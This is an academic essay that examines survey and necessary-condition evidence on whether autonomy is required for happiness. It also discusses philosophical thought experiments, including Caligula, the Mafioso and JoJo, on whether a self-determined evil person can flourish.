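The most direct comparison of the United States and East Asia is *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results from 36 samples, with 12,906 people in total. The average correlation between autonomy and subjective well-being (feeling good and being satisfied with one's life) was 0.46. It was 0.48 in the American samples and 0.43 in the East Asian ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

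That rules out a large difference between the two regions, but not a small one. Yu and colleagues calculate that they had only a 41% chance of detecting a small difference if one existed. Results also varied widely within each region, and the correlations in individual samples ranged from 0.10 to 0.71. Most participants were young, with an average age of about 21 in the typical sample.

Later research has not supported the critics either. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) pooled studies of young people and found that the link between autonomy and well-being was stronger in more collectivist countries. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) used 881 samples and 443,556 people, and found that other people's support for a person's three needs was strongly related to subjective well-being. Their results were generally stable across cultures. So felt autonomy seems to go with well-being in many countries, at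 least among the students and workers whom psychologists usually survey.

### Whether autonomy makes people happy

A correlation of 0.46 does not show that autonomy causes happiness. Being cheerful may make people feel freer. Money or good health could also increase both autonomy and happiness, although Chen and colleagues accounted for some of that.

The questions about autonomy and happiness also overlap. "I feel I have been doing what really interests me" is supposed to measure autonomy, but it could reasonably appear in a happiness survey. People in a good mood also tend to give favourable answers to everything, which psychologists call halo bias. Both problems make the measured correlation larger than the real connection between self-determination and happiness.

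Some psychologists go further and treat the needs as part of well-being. Martela and Sheldon (2019), in *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, call satisfaction of the three needs the common core of subjective well-being and of well-being in the broader sense of living well. Yu and colleagues disagree with such definitions and prefer to count things like purpose and personal growth as predictors of happiness, since people may not agree that these are desirable. If Martela and Sheldon are right, a correlation between autonomy and well-being is partly a correlation between well-being and one of its own parts. We can't tell from the data whether they are right, because a correlation of 0.46 could arise whether autonomy is a cause of happiness or a part of well-being.

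Jason Payne and Ulrich Schimmack tried to separate autonomy's link to life satisfaction from the effect of good feelings. For *Why Autonomy Is Needed to Truly Live a Fulfilled Life*, they surveyed 496 adults in Canada and Britain and another 749 in Britain, and used a statistical model to adjust for halo bias, careless answers and personality. Competence and relatedness predicted life satisfaction mainly because people who had them felt better, but autonomy predicted it even among people with similar feelings.

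A strict hedonist would judge her life only by how it feels, and these people apparently did not. This fits the meta-analysis, in which autonomy correlated at 0.49 with life satisfaction and only 0.39 with positive feelings. However, people can judge their lives by things that do not benefit them. A man might be less satisfied with his life because his neighbour has a bigger house, but few would conclude that the size of the neighbour's house is part of his well-being. The result also makes autonomy look less important to happiness as a *feeling*, which is what the necessity claim is about.

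To find out whether autonomy causes happiness, researchers have to change how much autonomy people have. Good Medicine (2013) describes an experiment in which Kennon Sheldon and colleagues randomly assigned 181 people to pursue different kinds of goals for six months. Some tried to improve their circumstances, while others tried to feel more autonomous, more competent or closer to other people. According to the title of the experimenters' paper, "persistent pursuit" of the second kind of goal increased happiness.

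Random assignment is an advantage over a survey because the groups should be alike at the start. But if the benefit came mainly to people who persisted, as the title suggests, the comparison is no longer fully random, since they may have differed from those who gave up. A benefit from the three needs together would not show how much autonomy contributed.

Even a perfect experiment would leave open whether people need control over their lives to be happy. Suppose a nursing home let a randomly chosen half of its residents plan their own days while the staff planned everyone else's. If the first group became happier, that would show that control can make people happier. But some residents in the other group might still be very happy, and a comparison of averages would not reveal this. If the home later took control away from the first group and they became miserable, that would show the harm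 of losing control, but not that someone like the servant, who never had any, is miserable without it.

### Direct tests of necessity

Averages cannot settle a claim that allows no exceptions, so two recent papers instead use necessary condition analysis, a method Jan Dul introduced in 2016.

Each person becomes a dot on a chart. Autonomy increases from left to right, and satisfaction increases from bottom to top. Someone who is very satisfied despite having little autonomy would appear in the top left corner, so if satisfaction requires autonomy, that corner should be empty. The size of the effect is

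*d* = empty area in the corner ÷ total area in which dots could fall.

Researchers commonly treat a *d* of at least 0.1 as meaningful. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they use a computer to shuffle the scores thousands of times and count how often a gap that large appears.

Ding and Kuvaas used this method on 550 German employees and on 417 employees in Britain and the United States. The second group answered the questions about autonomy two weeks before the questions about well-being. The *d* for autonomy at work and life satisfaction was 0.11 in the German sample and 0.08 in the British and American one. Both results were statistically significant, and Ding and Kuvaas conclude that their findings largely support the theory.

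But they had left one person out of each calculation. With that person included, the German result falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant, and the British and American result falls to 0. A *d* of exactly 0 means that someone with the lowest autonomy score in the sample also gave the highest rating for life satisfaction.

Ding and Kuvaas disclose this exclusion and explain it. The method is very sensitive to unusual cases, and they take "necessary" to mean necessary for almost everybody. This approach makes sense for advising employers, who can reasonably ignore one exception in 417, but it cannot test the claim that *no one* can be deeply happy without self-determination, because the person they left out is the kind who would refute it.

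Still, one worker is weak evidence. She may have clicked the wrong button. The questions were also about autonomy at work, and many people with a domineering boss are free to do as they like outside work. Her life satisfaction score came from a single question, so she might have been satisfied without being deeply happy.

Ding and Kuvaas found that autonomy was a stronger condition for vigour at work, with *d* values of 0.27 and 0.26, and they did not have to exclude anyone. Vigour means having a lot of energy for one's job. People who feel pushed around at work unsurprisingly tend to lack it, but so do many happy people.

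Olafsen and Marescaux (2026) ran similar tests on three groups: 494 American and British employees, 604 people in two Norwegian organisations, and 299 Norwegian dental hygienists, of whom 167 answered again six months later. They conclude that autonomy is generally necessary for employees' well-being, although the results varied between groups.

The best evidence about happiness comes from the Norwegian organisations, where researchers asked people about their feelings as well as their satisfaction with life. Autonomy at work passed the test as a necessary condition for high life satisfaction, with a *d* of 0.12 or 0.15 depending on how one draws the edge of the empty corner. It did not pass for positive feelings, where *d* was 0.05 or 0.08 and not significant. If happiness is a felt state, the necessity claim fails on the measure closest to it.

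In many cases, people also need only a little autonomy. Olafsen and Marescaux measured engagement, which combines energy, enthusiasm and absorption in one's work, among the American and British employees. To reach an engagement score of 6 out of 7, well above the average of 4.3, a person needed an autonomy score of only 2.75 out of 7. That is below the scale's midpoint of 4, so somebody who on the whole disagreed that she had choice and freedom at work could still be highly engaged. Only the highest levels of engagement required a lot of autonomy. An engagement score of 6.5 required an autonomy score of 6, and the maximum engagement score required 6.75.

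These last figures are weak evidence about *deep* happiness, which is what the necessity claim concerns, rather than mere cheerfulness. They measure engagement, which is not the same as happiness, and few people reach the top of any scale. When only a handful do, one unusual person can change the figure completely.

More basically, we should expect the shuffling test to give a significant result whether autonomy is necessary for satisfaction or just helpful. Shuffling removes every connection between the two scores, so the test shows whether the corner is emptier than it would be if autonomy and satisfaction were unrelated, and we already know that they go together. Even if autonomy is just a common and replaceable cause of satisfaction, very satisfied people with little autonomy will be rare, and a sample of a few hundred may not include any.

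### How common happy people with little autonomy are

The correlation of 0.46 that Yu and colleagues found in their meta-analysis gives a rough idea of how many exceptions to expect. If autonomy and happiness both follow a bell curve, about 35% of people with below-average autonomy would be happier than average. Among the 10% with the least autonomy, nearly one in five would be happier than average, and about one in twenty would be in the happiest quarter.

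These figures could be wrong in either direction. Questionnaires are imprecise, so some people with low scores have more autonomy than they reported, and the true number of exceptions may be smaller. But overlapping questions and halo bias raise the correlation, which hides exceptions.

"The least autonomous tenth" also had more autonomy than the phrase suggests. In Chen and colleagues' survey, the average autonomy score was between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5 in every country, and the Norwegian employees averaged 5.4 out of 7. A person can be well below average in such a group and still choose her own friends, job and home. Very few university students or employees of ordinary firms have had someone else run their whole lives. Chen and colleagues say that studying poorer and less educated people would test more rigorously whether the need is universal.

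The surveys therefore make it likely that many people are happy with less autonomy than most, and that happiness does not rise strictly in step with autonomy. They do not establish that anyone is deeply happy with no autonomy. To find such a person, researchers would have to study the people who report high happiness and low autonomy instead of removing them from the chart. They could interview them, ask their relatives who makes the decisions, and come back a few years later. Some would turn out to have answered carelessly, and others would have plenty of freedom outside work. Whether autonomy is necessary for deep happiness would then depend on whether anyone remained who was deeply content in a life that other people ran.

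## Whether a fully self-determined mind can be evil

Surveys of students and employees give us some evidence about whether happiness requires self-determination, but to judge whether self-determination is enough for a flourishing life, we have to return to the cruel ruler. He counts against the claim that it is enough only if he is fully self-determined. If evil always involves a failure to govern oneself, then no evil mind is fully self-determined, and someone who defends the claim doesn't have to say whether a fully self-determined evil mind would live well.

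Real tyrants make poor test cases because someone who denies that a fully self-determined mind can be evil can usually find some fear, delusion or flatterer that had power over them. Philosophers therefore use imaginary cases.

### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who "aims solely to maximize the suffering of others" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). He has his facts right and reasons without error, so nobody could point out a missed fact or a contradiction in his plans. He inflicts pain because he knows how much it hurts. He can also be patient and reliable. He stores grain against famine because dead subjects cannot suffer, and he keeps his promises to his guards because nobody would serve him otherwise.

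Sharon Street, another American philosopher, used this figure in a 2009 paper about ideally coherent eccentrics. She holds that a person's reasons follow from the values that person happens to start with, together with the ordinary facts. A woman who cares about her garden, for example, has reason to water it in a drought, even on a day when she can't be bothered. But Street thinks there is nothing that everyone has to value, so she accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people.

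Street reaches her view largely by rejecting two alternatives. The first is realism, which says that some things are reasons for a person regardless of what anyone thinks. In an earlier paper, she argued that natural selection shaped human values by favoring those that helped our ancestors survive and have children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if these values also matched truths that had nothing to do with survival. She also rejects Kant's view that reason itself requires everyone to value humanity.

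Many philosophers object to Street that it sounds monstrous to say Caligula has reason to torture anyone. She replies, in part, that we should separate moral reasons from reasons in general. Saying that Caligula has reason to torture does not imply that his torture is morally acceptable, though people may hear it that way. The rest of us can still call him evil, and our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him.

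Street also compares moral commitments to love. A father's love for his daughter depends on the accident of her birth, but that doesn't weaken its hold on him. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to drive someone is different from its authority. The distinction matters because cravings also drive people, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict does not govern himself when he gives in to one. Unlike the addict, Caligula has thought about his aim and wants it to move him.

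Defenders of sufficiency who want to exclude the cruel ruler rely on the stronger reason-based account, which requires a person to respond to real reasons. If Street is right, however, Caligula's real reasons follow from his own values, and he responds to them perfectly. The stronger account excludes him only if some reasons against cruelty apply to him whatever he values.

A realist believes there are such reasons and that Caligula is blind to them. That would make him wrong about what is worth doing, but it would not obviously make him less self-governing. A country that passes cruel laws through its own parliament is as independent as one that passes kind laws. A realist who denies that Caligula is self-determined has to explain why people differ from countries in this respect.

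### Korsgaard's argument that a tyrant is not fully an agent

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, offers an explanation. She thinks that governing oneself already involves a commitment to morality, so a tyrant fails by a standard that comes from his own agency. Her argument, much shortened, runs as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
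2. To answer, a person needs a principle that tells her which desires to act on. Without one, her desires push her around and she does not really act.
3. By acting on principles, she makes herself into a single agent with an identity of her own. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution.
4. The principles must be universal, which means that every rational being could adopt them.
5. A person who treats her aims as worth pursuing because she has chosen them must also value her capacity to choose by reason. Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity".
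6. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too.
7. A tyrant does not, and so he fails to meet the standards that make someone an agent.

Korsgaard's comparison with a house makes it easier to understand this conclusion, which sounds absurd at first because tyrants obviously do things. A house is a shelter that people can live in. From that definition we also know what a good house is like, so we need no separate argument to show that a leaking roof is a fault. Similarly, she thinks an agent who acts on principles that others could not share is a defective agent.

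The comparison also raises a difficulty that, Lindeman notes, philosophers sometimes call the Problem of Bad Action. If a building has to provide shelter to count as a house, a building that gives no shelter is not a house at all, so it cannot be a bad one. By the same reasoning, a tyrant would be a sort of natural disaster rather than a bad agent, and it would make no sense to blame him. Korsgaard replies that someone who acts must at least be *trying* to follow the principles of practical reason, though he may do it badly. For example, a man may try to be kind but do it so clumsily that people resent him.

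That is a reasonable reply about the clumsy man, but it is harder to apply to Caligula, who is not trying to respect anyone. Korsgaard has to say that he is committed to valuing other people without knowing it, and that he is therefore mistaken by his own standards, even if he never reflects well enough to find out.

Whether Caligula has this hidden commitment depends on steps (4) to (6), and critics have attacked all of them. Several object to (5), arguing that something can make value possible without being valuable itself. Nobody could hear a string quartet without air, but a music lover need not value air for its own sake. So even if nothing would matter to Caligula unless he could choose, it does not follow that his capacity to choose matters. Korsgaard answers that the principles in question belong to the activity of reasoning, so we do not have to keep asking what gives them their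 value.

Even if Caligula values his capacity to choose, he may value it because it is *his*. Korsgaard thinks this is impossible because reasons, like the meanings of words, are public, so if I understand your reason, I have to give it some weight. But understanding a reason does not seem to require sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to move his rook, and this gives her a reason to block it. Likewise, Caligula can understand why his victims want him to stop without giving their reasons any weight.

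Critics including Gibbard and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen also think that the features common to all agents are too minimal to produce definite moral duties. Some philosophers respond by building more into rational agency. Michael Smith, for instance, adds principles of benevolence and non-interference. Caligula would violate both, but he could still plan, deliberate and control himself. If we include these principles only because we want rational agents to be decent, they do not show that an indecent person fails to govern himself.

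### Other faults in Caligula

Some philosophers condemn Caligula without questioning his ability to run his own life. Onora O'Neill, who defends a more modest version of Kant's view, starts from the fact that people are vulnerable and depend on one another. They need to reason together, so they need principles that everyone can follow. No group can coherently adopt a principle that destroys the agency of some of its members, which rules out coercion and deception.

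The argument is a good one for people who need each other, but an imaginary Caligula may be so powerful that he needs nobody's agreement. It is then unclear why his principles have to be ones that his victims could adopt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Engstrom makes a similar concession in another Kantian argument. He accepts that we can imagine a coherent Caligula without contradiction, but argues that, given general facts about moral feeling, mutual dependence and the need to coordinate, there are still no reasons to cause maximal suffering.

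This concession matters because the sufficiency claim covers possible minds as well as actual ones. If a Caligula is impossible only among creatures who have human feelings and depend on one another, a defender of sufficiency has not ruled out one who lacks those feelings and depends on nobody.

Philosophers closer to Hume place the fault in how the immoralist relates to other people. James Lenman wants to rule out torture for fun by appealing to what people would accept when they deliberate together over time. On his view, Caligula's failure is political and need not involve any defect in his own reflection. Dale Dorsey says that the immoralist is socially dysfunctional and undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as social beings. That may well be true of Caligula, but it doesn't show that he lacks self-determination, since plenty of hermits function badly in society and still decide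 for themselves how to live.

Street has since looked for an argument that every agent has a reason to be compassionate. In work published in 2016, she suggests that all agents share the problem of becoming attached to things they can lose. She explores a solution that draws on Buddhism, in which a person identifies with awareness as such, and not with their own particular point of view, and so takes up a standpoint that is not vulnerable to loss. Caligula stands to lose his power and his victims, so he may have this problem too. If so, he has a reason to give up his aim. But many people have reasons to change their lives and don't, and we don't usually conclude that they are not self-determined.

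### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection to Korsgaard uses the example of an idealised Mafioso, who does not care about humanity in himself or anyone else and lives by a code of strength and honour. Sometimes the code requires him to do something hideous that he would much rather avoid, and he makes himself do it because otherwise he could not respect himself.

The Mafioso is a better example than Caligula because he seems to do what Korsgaard says agents do. He steps back from his desires, judges them by a principle and holds himself together by obeying it. Korsgaard says that ordinary people get many of their obligations from roles they identify with, which she calls practical identities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Camille, who thinks of herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and so has obligations to her pupils, her compatriots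 and the people she loves. Being a Mafioso appears to work the same way.

Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's code does oblige him in a sense, because he endorses it and endorsement creates obligations. But she thinks he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he kept asking why his code matters, he would find that it matters only because he is a being who needs reasons to live by, and that other people are such beings too. He would then see that he has a deeper obligation to give up the code. He cannot justify his actions by principles that everyone could share, so he lacks the integrity that full agency requires.

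This answer depends on the steps about humanity that critics dispute. Also, if ending reflection too soon is enough to undermine a person's self-government, then some good people lack it too. A nurse who has looked after people for thirty years and never asked why kindness matters has reflected no further than the Mafioso, and perhaps less. It would be strange to say that she does not direct her own life.

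Korsgaard can reply that the nurse's principles would survive further reflection, while the Mafioso's would not. That may be true, but it means that the two differ in their principles, not in how they govern themselves by them. One can reasonably judge whether the Mafioso runs his own life by how he makes decisions today, whatever he would conclude after a much longer argument.

### Why care about being an agent?

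A tyrant who accepted all seven steps might still be unmoved. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who is told that he cannot count as an agent unless he aims to constitute himself, and who replies that he does not care. His central question is "But why should I be an agent?" He is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. Ferrero (2009) quotes the speech at length in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*.

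The objection applies to constitutivism in general, the view that the norms of reason and morality come from the nature of agency. Enoch compares agency with a game. The rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but they matter only to someone with a reason to play, and they do not supply that reason. If agency works like chess, its rules bind a person only if she has a separate reason to be an agent. That reason would have to come from outside agency, so constitutivism could not explain every reason.

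Ferrero replies that we cannot step outside agency the way we can step outside chess. A chess player can stop mid-game and wonder whether chess is worth her time. While she wonders, she is not playing chess, but she is still exercising agency, because wondering what to do is something agents do. The same is true when the question is about agency itself. A person considering a sleeping pill is deciding whether to suspend her agency for the night, and she weighs reasons to decide. The shmagent who argues with philosophers about whether to be an agent is also asking for reasons, so he is already taking part in the activity he claims not to care about.

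Ferrero means that nobody can challenge agency's standards from outside agency by asking for a reason to accept them. He allows that not every being has to be an agent, and that people can stop being agents, as when they fall asleep or lose consciousness.

Enoch objects that an activity's rules do not give people reasons merely because they cannot avoid the activity. A prisoner whose guards make him play cards all day cannot avoid the game, but he may have no reason to play it well. Constitutivists answer that questions about what one has reason to do can arise only for an agent, so no one can seriously ask them about agency as a whole.

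Others think that both sides have put too much weight on whether we can escape agency. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that philosophers greatly overestimate the force of Enoch's objection because they misunderstand where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different defense of constitutivism, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents in the first place. In *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, Hanson (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that a certain kind of escapability is a hallmark of constitutive norms.

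Enoch's objection is less useful here than it looks. He asks whether a tyrant has any reason to care about being an agent, but the argument against sufficiency requires a tyrant who is self-determined. If Korsgaard were right about what self-government involves, a Caligula who said he was happy to be a shmagent would be admitting that he does not govern himself. A defender of sufficiency could accept this and still hold that self-determination is enough for deep happiness.

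Ferrero's reply does not exclude Caligula either. The agency he considers inescapable is the capacity to shape one's conduct by what one takes to be reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. Caligula has that capacity, since he can explain to his architect why he wants the new prison closer to the palace. Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether definite moral requirements follow from agency in this sense. Caligula therefore has the kind of agency that we plainly cannot escape. Korsgaard's richer kind would exclude him, but only if her argument from humanity succeeds, and that is the part of her theory that most needs defending.

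Suppose it does fail, and a defender of sufficiency keeps the word "agent" for people who respect others. Caligula will still make plans, think about his aims and live by values he would not give up, so calling him a "shmagent" does not make him less self-determined in the ordinary sense.

### JoJo and the ability to see what is wrong

The usual account of Caligula leaves out his childhood, but the American philosopher Susan Wolf gives her example, JoJo, an upbringing that explains a great deal about him. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, and he grows up at his father's side, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether this is the sort of person he wants to be, he answers that it is.

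Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing may have left him unable to see that it is wrong. Responsibility requires the ability to recognise what is good and bad and to correct oneself accordingly, and a person can lack this ability even when he acts on desires he fully endorses.

Frankfurt applies no such test. In his later work, he responds to the regress of endorsements by saying that a person need not endorse each endorsement in turn. She only has to be wholehearted, meaning that she is not divided about what she wants and has no wish to change it. People can be wholehearted about raising children, collecting stamps or persecuting their neighbours. JoJo has no doubts about his way of life, so on Frankfurt's account JoJo's will is his own.

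Wolf and Frankfurt need not disagree about whether JoJo is self-determined, because a person may be self-determined without being responsible for what he does. We might excuse JoJo because he never had a fair chance to learn better, and still say that he runs his own life. Similarly, courts sometimes treat a man leniently for breaking a law he had no way of knowing about, without suggesting that someone else made his decisions.

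A more direct objection is that JoJo's upbringing makes his values foreign to him, but this is hard to apply to JoJo alone. A boy with a gentle father might go with him to visit the sick, admire him, and grow up gentle. As an adult, he would be as incapable of becoming a torturer as JoJo is of becoming a nurse. If JoJo's cruelty is not his own because he absorbed it from his father, then this man's kindness is not his own either.

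We could avoid this result by counting the ability to see what is right as part of self-determination, since the gentle man has that ability and JoJo does not. But that would return us to the stronger reason-based account, and their different histories would no longer explain why one is self-determined and the other is not.

The indoctrinated servant is a problem for anyone who wants to count JoJo as self-determined. Her family shaped her values when she was too young to question them, as JoJo's father shaped his. If we say that her values are not her own, we should probably say the same about JoJo's. Her family punished questions, while JoJo's father may simply have set an example, and that difference may be relevant. But if his father also beat him for showing pity, the difference disappears, and on a historical account JoJo's values are no more his own than the servant's are hers.

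### Which accounts let them through

The table below applies the three accounts of what makes a will one's own to Caligula, the Mafioso and JoJo. The reason-based account has two columns because its weaker version requires only that a person reason well from her own starting point.

| | Endorsement | History | Reason (weaker) | Reason (stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula | Passes | Passes, unless somebody manipulated him | Passes | Fails, unless Street is right |
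| The Mafioso | Passes | Depends on how he came to the code | Passes | Fails, unless Street is right |
| JoJo | Passes | Doubtful, because of his father | Passes, if he reasons well from his values | Fails, unless Street is right |

All three count as self-determined on an endorsement account. A historical account may exclude JoJo, but we can imagine any past for Caligula. He might have grown up in a kind family, read widely, and reached his aim on his own after years of thought. Such a past is implausible for a human being, but it isn't contradictory.

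The stronger reason-based account is therefore the only one that could exclude every evil mind. It does so only if there are reasons against cruelty that do not depend on what a person values, and if missing those reasons is a failure of self-government. Realists typically defend the first condition, but some see no need for the second. Korsgaard tries to establish both at once, but her steps from valuing oneself to valuing everyone are too weak to support that conclusion. It seems more plausible that Caligula is self-determined. To deny this, a defender of sufficiency has to rely on a disputed theory of reasons, while her opponent needs only the ordinary idea of someone who runs his own life.

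We cannot use logic to convince everyone that suffering is bad, and knowing more may not convince them either. Perhaps most people would come to see it if they thought for long enough and really understood what suffering is like. Badhwar needs a similar claim about everyone to show that a torturer cannot both think for himself and face the facts. But Gibbard's Caligula already understands what suffering is like, and this makes him better at causing it. To claim that he must be missing something, we would have to count the badness of suffering as one of the facts, and he would say that he does not accept this.

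### Whether people can make cruelty fully their own

Psychologists who study self-determination raise a different doubt, about real people. In Deci and Ryan's theory, a person can adopt a value from others more or less completely. A boy might share his toys to avoid punishment or guilt. Later he may come to think sharing is important. He has fully *integrated* the value when it also fits with his other values and his psychological needs.

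The theory implies that some values are harder to integrate than others, because they conflict with those needs. Cruelty is a plausible example, since people need to feel close to others and hurting them gets in the way. A torturer may therefore have to keep his work separate from the rest of his life. He might drink in the evenings, tell himself that the prisoners are not really people, and never mention his work at home. If so, he is less self-determined than he claims, even though nobody gives him orders.

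The study of four countries by Chirkov and colleagues offers a little indirect support. They found that people tended to have internalised customs that treat everyone as equals more fully than customs that rank some people above others. This is what we would expect if human needs make some values easier to accept than others. But the ranking customs they studied, such as deferring to one's elders, are much milder than torture, and a difference in averages does not show that nobody can wholeheartedly accept a harsh custom.

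The ordinary questionnaires would not settle the matter either, because JoJo would happily agree that his choices express who he really is. To find out whether he had integrated his cruelty, a psychologist would have to look for signs of conflict that he does not report, such as avoiding thoughts of his victims or becoming defensive when somebody mentions them. Some cruel people would surely show such signs, but it is much less certain that all of them would.

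The Mafioso is a particularly difficult case for the theory because his cruelty need not cut him off from everyone. He may have a devoted wife, four children and friends who would die for him, and he may hurt only outsiders. Following his code together might even bring him closer to the people he loves. To show that he cannot fully integrate his code, a psychologist would need evidence that cruelty to strangers damages a man's closeness to his own family and friends. Caligula is imaginary, so we can suppose that he has no human need for closeness at all.

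## Whether a self-determined but evil person can live well

Even if Caligula and the Mafioso govern themselves, a critic of the sufficiency claim still has to show that their lives go badly *for them*, which is premise (2) of the critic's argument. In the fourth century BC, Plato tried to show this about tyrants, and philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeded.

### Plato's tyrants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a teacher of rhetoric called Polus offers Archelaus, the king of Macedon, as proof that a wicked man can be happy. Archelaus was a slave's son with no right to the throne. He took it by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his half-brother, a boy of seven whom he threw into a well. Polus is sure that people would envy him if they were honest. Socrates replies that if he had to choose, he would rather suffer injustice than commit it. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

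1. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is either more painful or worse.
3. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing injustice is worse than suffering it.
5. So nobody should prefer doing injustice to suffering it.

Polus grants (1), and Callicles, who takes over the argument, thinks that was a mistake. Callicles holds that injustice is more shameful only by convention, and that by nature the strong are right to take what they want.

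Modern readers more often reject the step from (4) to (5), because (4) leaves out *whom* injustice is worse for. Throwing a child into a well is terrible for the child, and that may be why it is shameful. But this gives Archelaus a reason to prefer being the victim only if the murder is also worse for him, and the first three steps don't show that it is. Socrates then compares injustice to a disease of the soul and punishment to medicine. If the comparison holds, injustice is bad for Archelaus, but Polus could ask why it counts as a disease when Archelaus feels well.

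In the *Republic*, Plato says that one lawless desire has taken over the tyrant's soul and enslaved his reason. The tyrant is never satisfied, has no real friends, and fears the people he has wronged. This may well be true of many dictators. But someone who thinks self-determination is enough for happiness can accept all of it, because this tyrant is miserable because he doesn't govern himself. Caligula has his desires in much better order. To refute the sufficiency claim, a critic needs a tyrant who governs himself and still lives badly.

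### Cahn's happy immoralist

Cahn (2004), in *The Happy Immoralist*, describes a man called Fred, whom he based on several people he had known. Fred wants fame, wealth and a reputation for honesty. He is thoroughly dishonest and has no interest in friends or truth, but through cunning and luck he has gained all three. He has no worries, and he enjoys hearing people praise his integrity. Cahn concludes that Fred is happy, and that when we deny it, the truth is only that "we are not happy with him."

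Fred is meant as a counterexample to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that great happiness, unlike euphoria, must come from "something related to what is deep in human nature", such as affection for children and friends, the desire to work, or love of freedom and truth. *True Happiness*, by Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, cites her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) for the similar view that a Nazi commandant who thoroughly enjoys his work in a death camp cannot really be happy.

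Foot's examples fit Fred well, since his pleasures are rather shallow and he loves nobody. They are less help with the commandant, who might adore his children, have old friends and take pride in working hard, all of which are on Foot's list of sources of happiness. To exclude him, she has to add that great happiness cannot come from evil work, which is the point in dispute. Her appeal to human nature also has little bearing on an imaginary Caligula who does not share that nature.

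Murphy, in *The Unhappy Immoralist*, replies that Cahn has begged the question by assuming that Fred is happy. Murphy reads Plato as proposing a better understanding of the word "happiness", in which full happiness is the satisfaction of having a personality where everything a complete human life requires fits together. Fred lacks integrity, moral emotions and the capacity for true friendship, so he can have a great deal of pleasure but not full happiness. Murphy admits that this revises ordinary usage. He compares it to Socrates' claim that nobody can harm a good man, which depends on taking "harm" to mean a loss of moral integrity.

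Murphy also takes an argument about Fred's state of mind from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Someone who lives for praise and luxury will get bored and have to keep finding new desires to satisfy. And because Fred's good name depends on other people, Murphy thinks Fred must fear losing it, even if he represses the fear.

A real fraud seems likely to be secretly terrified, because he would have to remember his lies and watch for anyone who might expose him. But some frauds presumably manage not to worry, just as many mothers are happy without being secretly terrified, even though their happiness depends on things they cannot control, such as their children's health.

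If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, Fred's lack of friends is a more serious problem for Cahn. But the Mafioso can still have friends, because he is treacherous only to outsiders.

Murphy finally says that he pities Fred, and asks why he would if he thought Fred was truly happy. His reaction counts a little against Hooker's claim that we do not feel sorry for people who fail to live morally. Readers evidently differ, and Christopher Gowans, in the title of another reply to Cahn, asks whether Fred deserves our derision or our compassion. But people usually pity someone because they already believe he is badly off, so their pity can't do much to support that belief.

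According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Cahn answered Murphy with two more examples of people whose immoral acts seem to make them happier. More examples will not settle the disagreement, because Cahn and Murphy mostly use "happiness" to mean different things. If happiness is a lasting state of mind, Cahn is right that Fred can have it, and Murphy more or less concedes this when he allows that Fred may be happy "in some limited way". But Murphy's main claim is that Fred's life is not a good one for Fred, and Fred's contentment does not refute that.

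### Three verdicts

Callicles would say that a cruel ruler who is successful and content flourishes, and that we should admire him for it. Many modern philosophers would agree that he flourishes but deny that his life is admirable. Plato, Aristotle and Foot would say that he does not flourish.

The disagreement between Callicles and the modern philosophers is about morality. They can hold the same theory of well-being. Only the third verdict supports premise (2). The main theories of well-being divide as follows:

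| Theory | Does the ruler flourish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | His life is full of pleasure |
| Desire theory | Yes | He gets what he wants |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | Yes, if his values are his own | He is satisfied and knows the facts of his life |
| Raibley's value realisation | Yes, if his aims suit his emotions and he can keep pursuing them | He succeeds by his own values |
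| Hooker's list | Largely, if he also has friends, knowledge and innocent pleasures | Living morally is not a separate element |
| Raz's worthwhile goals | No, if he wants the terror for its own sake | Success in a worthless aim does him no good |
| Badhwar's happiness in a worthwhile life | No | His happiness is not in a worthwhile life |
| Aristotle's virtuous activity | No | He lacks the virtues |

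On Sumner's theory, Caligula is doing well if he formed his aim on his own. But if JoJo's values are really his father's, the theory implies that we cannot judge from his contentment how well he is doing.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, report that modern moral philosophers have tended to think the wicked can thrive, largely because that view seems plausible or even obvious. Philosophers who make virtue part of well-being usually give it such a large role that a vicious person cannot flourish. They could instead treat virtue as one good among several, so that wealth and friends might make up for a wicked person's lack of it, but Kneer and Haybron find that philosophers rarely, if ever, openly take this position. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, allows that an immoral person might flourish, though she thinks virtue offers the best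 chance of flourishing.

### Whether malicious desires count

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that desire theorists don't need to exclude any of Caligula's desires, even though doing so might let them avoid calling his life a good one. He defends a simple theory on which getting something you want for its own sake is good for you in proportion to how strongly you want it, as long as you still want it when you get it. The welfare in a life is the sum of these satisfactions minus the frustrations. If Caligula's desire for his victims to suffer is as strong as a nurse's desire for her patients to recover, and both get what they want, they gain the same amount of welfare.

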